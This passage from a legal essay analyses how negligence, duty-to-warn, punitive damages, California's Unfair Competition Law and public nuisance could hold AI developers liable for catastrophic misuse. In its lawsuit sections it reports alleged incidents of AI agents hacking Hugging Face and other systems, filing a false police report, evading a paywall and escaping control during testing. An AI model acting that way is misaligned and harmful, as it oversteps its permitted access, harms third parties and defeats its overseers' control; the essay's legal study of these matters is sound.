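where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In the pandemic example, P is 1 in 10,000 a year and L is a million deaths at $10 million each, or $10 trillion. P × L is therefore $1 billion a year. A developer that could remove the danger for $300 million a year would be negligent if it did not. This calculation includes every death, wherever it occurs and whoever it is, while the test for what investors must know includes only the effect on the company.

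Following common practice is not always a defense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which the court ruled against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio, even though most tugs then had none. They argue that voluntary standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework can already carry legal weight, because courts may use them to judge what was reasonable.

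The disclosure laws could also help a negligence plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and such violations could include breaking a framework that SB 53 requires. They also note that injuries have to be foreseeable, and that developers' acknowledgments of misuse help establish this. For example, after an attack with a biological weapon, Anthropic could hardly say it had not foreseen one, given what it told investors in its registration statement.

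Negligence law is weak as a safety rule because nobody finds out what it requires until after an injury. Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, objects that a jury may have to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. The jurors will usually not be experts. A developer can be careful, but it has no list of tests that would satisfy a court. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this. They would give tort law a secondary role, and would choose regulation if they had to pick between the two.

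### People the developer could not have named

A driver owes a duty of care to everyone on the road, even without knowing who they are. The requirement of an identifiable victim comes mainly from a narrower class of cases in which the defendant failed to protect someone from a third person.

The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, and the patient later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the person a patient threatens. Four years later, the court declined to extend this duty to Alameda County, which had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood. He killed one within a day,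 and the child's parents sued. They lost partly because he had not threatened a specific child.

OpenAI is relying on this line of cases after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then herself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its employees discussed telling the police but decided against it. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she then opened a second account.

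Victims, their families and the province have sued OpenAI in California. In its motion to dismiss, the company denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI can use those numbers to argue that it took reasonable care, but the court will reach that question only if the company owed the victims a duty. OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, so a Canadian court may decide them. The latest ruling, described in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), made the chat records public and did not address liability.

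OpenAI's argument is strongest against the claim that it should have called the police. It would be even stronger for a developer that sees a user asking about pathogens, since that user may not have threatened anyone. It is much weaker against a claim that the company supplied a dangerous product with poor safeguards, because the plaintiff then alleges that the company helped create the danger, which is closer to careless driving than to a therapist's failure to warn.

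A federal judge in Florida took this broader view in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. The judge reasoned that a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a "generalised and foreseeable risk of harm to others", in the words of the legal blog AI Laws. But the teenager was a user of the chatbot. The companies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, AI CERTs reported, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

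Courts can also deny a duty because too many people would benefit from it. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a construction worker said he had caught Covid-19 because his employer ignored health rules. His wife caught it too and became seriously ill. California's Supreme Court accepted that employers can foresee such infections, but held that they owe no duty to protect workers' families from them, because the number of possible claims had no clear limit. A developer sued over a pandemic would cite this decision. The plaintiffs could answer that the court was worried about burdening every employer in the state, while only a few companies build frontier models.

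### A crime between the model and the victim

Courts used to hold that a crime by someone else broke the chain of causation. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to let a suit proceed if the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. They warn that foreseeability is flexible and that states differ widely, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for shootings.

Terrorism cases suggest how a court might treat a claim over a pathogen. In 1998 and 1999, two federal appeals courts rejected suits against fertilizer makers over the bombings of the Oklahoma City federal building and the World Trade Center. Both considered the bombers' crimes too remote from an ordinary sale of fertilizer. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed people injured on the ground on September 11, 2001, to sue the airlines. He held that the airlines owed them a duty and could have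 foreseen that hijackers might crash a plane.

A model that a developer runs on its own computers is more like the airliner, because the developer can refuse any request, as an airline can stop a passenger at the gate. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like the fertilizer, because the developer has lost control of it by the time someone misuses it. The fertilizer comparison is imperfect, though, because few fertilizer makers had published warnings about bombs made from their products, while many AI developers have published research on how their models might help make weapons.

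Proving what the model contributed may be harder. The plaintiffs would have to find out that the attacker used AI, identify the model, and show that the attacker would have failed without it. Chat logs could settle the first two points if the developer kept them, but the developer could still argue that a textbook or a competitor's model would have worked just as well. In California, defendants can no longer argue that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", although they can still contest causation and foreseeability (DLA Piper, 2026).

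No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for a user's violence against someone else, but several cases raise the question. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone. In a suit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Two more suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News reported that one, by the executor of his mother's estate, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions that people were conspiring against him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the other. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't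 be halted* (2026), that ruling concerned overlapping proceedings in state court, so it offers little evidence of whether developers owe a duty to bystanders.

The ruling most relevant to a suspicious user came the same day, in *Doe v. OpenAI*. A woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. According to her court filing, OpenAI's systems had earlier flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned it. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologized to him. She sued for negligence and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to someone who is drunk.

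OpenAI had already suspended the alleged stalker's accounts when Judge Harold Kahn ordered it to keep them suspended until a hearing on May 6. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Kahn also ordered the company to give the plaintiff's lawyers the chat logs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises a First Amendment objection because the man lost access to a means of communication without taking part in the case.

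The order shows that a court can make a developer act before a user does further harm. But it depended on a woman whom the man had already harassed and who knew he was using ChatGPT. If the only warning had been the weapons flag, nobody outside the company would have known about it, so nobody outside would have had a reason to sue.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if a court found a developer negligent after a pandemic, the developer could not pay for the harm. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. If the developer that could remove a $10 trillion danger for $300 million a year is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is 0.0001 × $1 trillion, or $100 million a year. It therefore saves money by omitting a precaution that negligence law requires. Courts may further weaken the incentive to comply because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, judges sometimes limit liability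 they consider enormous or indeterminate.

Governments have dealt with this before by legislating who pays. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. After September 11, Congress capped the airlines' liability at the level of their insurance and set up a public fund that paid victims about $7 billion. AI developers might welcome a cap. Hoodline (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit frontier developers' liability for "critical harms". Without a matching duty to take precautions, a cap would further reduce developers' incentive to take them.

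Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes going the other way in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts charge developers for the catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, normally as punishment for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also award them when an ordinary accident reveals that the developer was running a risk too large for it to pay for or insure. In simplified form, the extra amount in each case would be:

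D = p(H − W) / n

Here p is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, H is the harm, W is what the developer could pay, and n is the number of smaller cases a year in which victims are likely to win. With the figures above, p(H − W) is 0.0001 × $9 trillion, or $900 million. If victims win three smaller cases a year, the developer pays an extra $300 million in each. These payments and the $100 million it already stood to lose add up to the full $1 billion, so the developer has a reason to spend $300 million on the precaution.

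Weil's proposal is an ingenious answer to insolvency, and it would also work for a disaster that left nobody alive to sue. Weil would concentrate the damages on accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely, so that developers do not just suppress the small accidents. A developer might face such damages if someone poisoned a few neighbors with a model's help and the same weak safeguard would also have let through a request about a pandemic virus.

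American law makes the proposal hard to adopt. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so the legislature would probably have to change the rule. The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the case. If the poisoned neighbors received $5 million in compensation, $300 million in punitive damages would be 60 times as much. In 1993, before it tightened the limits, the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but the potential victim in that case was the company that had sued.

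The calculation also depends on a probability nobody knows. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages in each case fall from $300 million to $30 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. And the proposal works only if smaller accidents happen first. If a user asks a model about a pathogen, tells no one and succeeds at the first attempt, the courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages against the developer.

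## Suing to stop a risk before anyone is harmed

Weil's damages depend on smaller accidents happening first, but a court can also order a company to stop a practice before it hurts anyone. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for such an order against five leading AI developers. Four days later, California's attorney general brought a narrower suit against OpenAI alone.

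### The order the nonprofits want

Four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seven legal entities in all. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order that would bar the developers from building or deploying a system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research aimed at more capable systems. Existing products could apparently stay on the market.

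Much of the evidence concerns AI agents that misbehaved on the open internet. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite the attack on Hugging Face. They also allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database, and that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These examples do little to show that Google, Meta or SpaceX did anything wrong, so the case against those three depends more on what their own people have said about the danger.

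The plaintiffs quote much of this, including Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper's discussion of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable harm, from an amendment the company had filed with the SEC two days earlier.

Some of these quotations are much better evidence than others. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A Hawaii resident used the remark in an earlier federal suit to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show it was safe. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff conceded that Altman was probably joking. Anthropic's filing is harder to dismiss, because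 the company is liable to investors for what it contains.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it. No answer or ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

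### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of these is a separate ground for suing. Under the UCL, a judge can forbid a practice that a company only "proposes" to engage in, so no one has to wait for the harm. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction and the return of money the company took from them, but not damages. Only public officials can seek civil penalties. A judge decides the case without a jury.

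Under the UCL's "unlawful" prong, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another law, even if that law gives private citizens no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, an offense that only public officials could otherwise pursue.

The clearest law the nonprofits borrow is public nuisance. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they allege that the developers endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. That closely follows the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

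- using AI systems to build ever better AI systems
- trying to build AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence)
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain

Of these practices, only hacking clearly resembles something a specific statute prohibits, and even that statute doesn't fit exactly. California's computer-crime statute applies to a person who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. The plaintiffs could argue that a company acts knowingly if it runs agents it knows may break into other systems, but that would stretch the statute. No law prohibits building a superintelligence, so to challenge that the plaintiffs would have to rely on public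 nuisance or the "unfair" prong.

A practice can be unfair without violating any other law. California's appeals courts disagree about the test in cases not brought by a business competitor, and the state's Supreme Court has not settled the question. Some courts weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness. Others ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in a particular statute, or apply the FTC's test for unfair practices. The weighing test suits the nonprofits best, since even a small chance of a million deaths counts for a lot. But a judge applying it would also have to estimate the value of medicines and other benefits from models that do not yet exist. A court that wanted a statutory policy could look to SB 53, though that law relies mainly on transparency.

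### Getting into a state court

The federal standing rules that make it hard to sue over a future pandemic come from Article III of the US Constitution, which does not bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent. If the developers moved the case to federal court and the judge found that the nonprofits lacked standing, the judge would normally have to send it back to state court.

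In 2004, California voters passed Proposition 64, which added a requirement that private plaintiffs suing under the UCL must have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge. Before then, anyone could sue on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from garages and other small businesses over minor violations.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) made that requirement easier for organizations to meet. The association, which represents doctors, accused the insurer Aetna of threatening to punish those who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members about it. The California Supreme Court held that this was enough to let the association sue. An organization can count staff time as a loss if the time was spent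 responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but not if it was spent on the lawsuit itself.

The nonprofits are relying on this decision. They say they have had to move resources from other work to address threats from AI, and EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable Education Fund is among the groups saying so. The developers will probably ask what work each group gave up and which company's conduct made it do so. An organization such as the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to warn people about AI, may struggle to show that doing so diverted it from other work. Public Citizen, a general consumer group, can more naturally argue that it diverted resources.

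The developers could also challenge the 2023 decision. Proposition 64 refers to federal standing requirements, and in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against a policy. But only California's Supreme Court could overrule its own decision on those grounds, and a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow it. Standing may therefore be one of the easier problems for the nonprofits.

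### Public nuisance

A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Old examples include blocking a road and filling a neighborhood with smoke. Public nuisance law is attractive for catastrophic misuse because it protects the public as a whole, so nobody has to identify who will be hurt. A private plaintiff who sues directly for public nuisance must normally have suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. The nonprofits hope that bringing the nuisance claim through the UCL will let them rely on their lost staff time instead, but the developers may argue that this evades the special injury requirement.

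Courts disagree about whether a product can be a public nuisance. Rhode Island won a jury verdict against makers of lead paint, but the state's Supreme Court overturned it in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint by the time it poisoned children. But in a similar case in 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the suit began.

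The opioid cases are just as inconsistent. In November 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful drugs. The same month, a California judge ruled for four opioid makers after a trial. But in 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had helped cause a nuisance in the city by filling suspicious prescriptions.

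An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers is in a weaker position than the paint makers were in Rhode Island, because it still controls the model when the harm occurs. The attack on Hugging Face is even closer to a traditional nuisance, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage, much as a factory's smoke does, and OpenAI was not selling anything to the attacker.

All these cases concerned harm that had already begun. Courts can stop a nuisance in advance, but they usually require a high probability of serious harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical-waste landfill and dig up the waste, although the site had state permits and the disaster that residents feared had not happened. Experts had testified that the chemicals could leak, burn or explode, and the court found that serious harm was highly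 probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wrote that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very severe. The nonprofits would need a California judge to accept Ryan's view. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model causes a pandemic would not meet the majority's test, even though a pandemic could kill far more people than the landfill could.

### How the developers could defend themselves

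An obvious defense is that the harm is speculative. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists at the collider had studied that possibility and found no danger, whereas the AI developers have published warnings about their own technology. Those warnings make the nonprofits' case more credible, but they do not prove all of it. Amodei's 25% is a guess about how AI in general will turn out. It does not show that Anthropic's next model would cause a disaster, or that stopping five American developers would prevent one while Chinese laboratories carried on.

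In 1984 activists persuaded a court to block a new technology before it had hurt anyone, obtaining an injunction against a University of California plan to spray genetically modified bacteria on potato plants. An appeals court upheld that part of the order the next year. The activists won because a statute required a federal agency to study the experiment's environmental effects, and the agency had approved it without doing so properly. AI developers need no federal approval to train a model, so the nonprofits have no faulty approval to challenge.

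The developers can also argue that the legislature should decide the question. California judges may decline to hear a UCL case that would make them do a regulator's work. In 2007 an appeals court refused on this ground to decide whether a chain of nursing homes was giving patients the required hours of care. The nonprofits can reply that a health department already oversaw those homes, while no California agency decides whether a frontier model is safe to build. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September does not fill that role. It calls for outside safety checks but, according to EconoTimes, has no mandatory timeline or sanction. Even so, few judges will want to set national AI policy by themselves, especially while Congress is considering AI bills.

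A more technical defense relies on *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor. The developers could argue that SB 53 creates one, because the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to require publication and reporting instead of imposing a ban.

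This argument looks weak. Under *Cel-Tech*, a law creates a safe harbor only if it makes conduct lawful, not if it merely fails to prohibit it. SB 53 does not state that a developer may build any model it likes once it has published a safety framework. The legislative history also gives developers little support. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill, but his veto is poor evidence that legislators wanted to permit such releases.

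The best defense is probably that the order is too broad to supervise. An injunction has to be clear enough that a company knows when it is in contempt. If Google trained a model that wrote better code than its predecessor but answered biology questions less well, it would be unclear whether the new model was "more capable". It is also unclear whether the order would prohibit giving an old model better tools. To enforce the ban on autonomous research, a judge would have to decide how much human direction is enough when AI systems already write much of the developers' code.

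In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems much stronger than the case for the injunction the nonprofits seek, which seems right. He also objects that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, when nobody can perfectly predict aircraft or medicines either. But the comparison partly supports the nonprofits, because regulators must approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them.

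A court that found a violation could order something narrower than a freeze, such as secure test environments or an outside reviewer like the one in the Meta settlement. A court order would also have an advantage over a voluntary pause, because companies that each obey an injunction have not agreed with one another to slow down AI development. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally making such an agreement.

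### California's narrower suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, also under the UCL and public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of breaking its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

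OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

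Bonta avoids most of the nonprofits' difficulties. As a public official, he does not have to show that his office lost money or property, and he can sue for public nuisance without a special injury. He was also able to subpoena OpenAI before filing, though he complains that the company gave him little. His central example is a harm that has already happened to a named victim. He wants the court to stop particular practices and end the alleged nuisance rather than forbid every more capable model.

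The financial threat is hard to estimate. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 lost-control incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That would be a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high largely because the company had made so many misleading communications. If a judge counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The allegations of deception could therefore cost OpenAI far more than those about the attacks. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

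Florida has gone further than California in one respect, by asking in September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). That motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This may be the closest any lawsuit has come to changing how a developer builds frontier models. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, since OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra in August and was under heavy pressure over Hugging Face.

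### Crimes that need no victim

Criminal law often punishes dangerous conduct even when nobody gets hurt. What the prosecutor has to prove instead is a state of mind:

| Law | Conduct it punishes | Required mental state |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reckless endangerment statute | Creating a substantial risk of serious injury to another person | Recklessness: knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it |
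| Federal biological weapons statute | Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or possessing one without a peaceful justification | Knowledge, plus the purpose of using it as a weapon for the gravest offense |
| Federal ban on teaching weapon-making | Teaching someone to make or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that someone use the teaching for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |

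A user who makes a pathogen as a weapon commits a federal crime even before releasing it. The developer whose model helped almost certainly does not, because it has no such purpose and usually knows nothing about the user. The ban on teaching people to make such weapons comes closest to covering a chatbot that gives instructions, but it also requires the developer to know what the recipient intends. A company whose staff had read a user's plans and left the account open would therefore face more legal risk than one whose staff had not read them.

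Recklessness is easier to prove, and a developer's internal test results could show that it knew about a risk. But prosecutors usually bring endangerment charges over acts that create immediate danger, such as firing a gun near a crowd, and a developer could argue that a small chance of a future attack is not a "substantial" risk or that its model's benefits justify the risk. California has no general offense of reckless endangerment, so the nonprofits cannot base a UCL claim on one. No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier developer under any of these laws.
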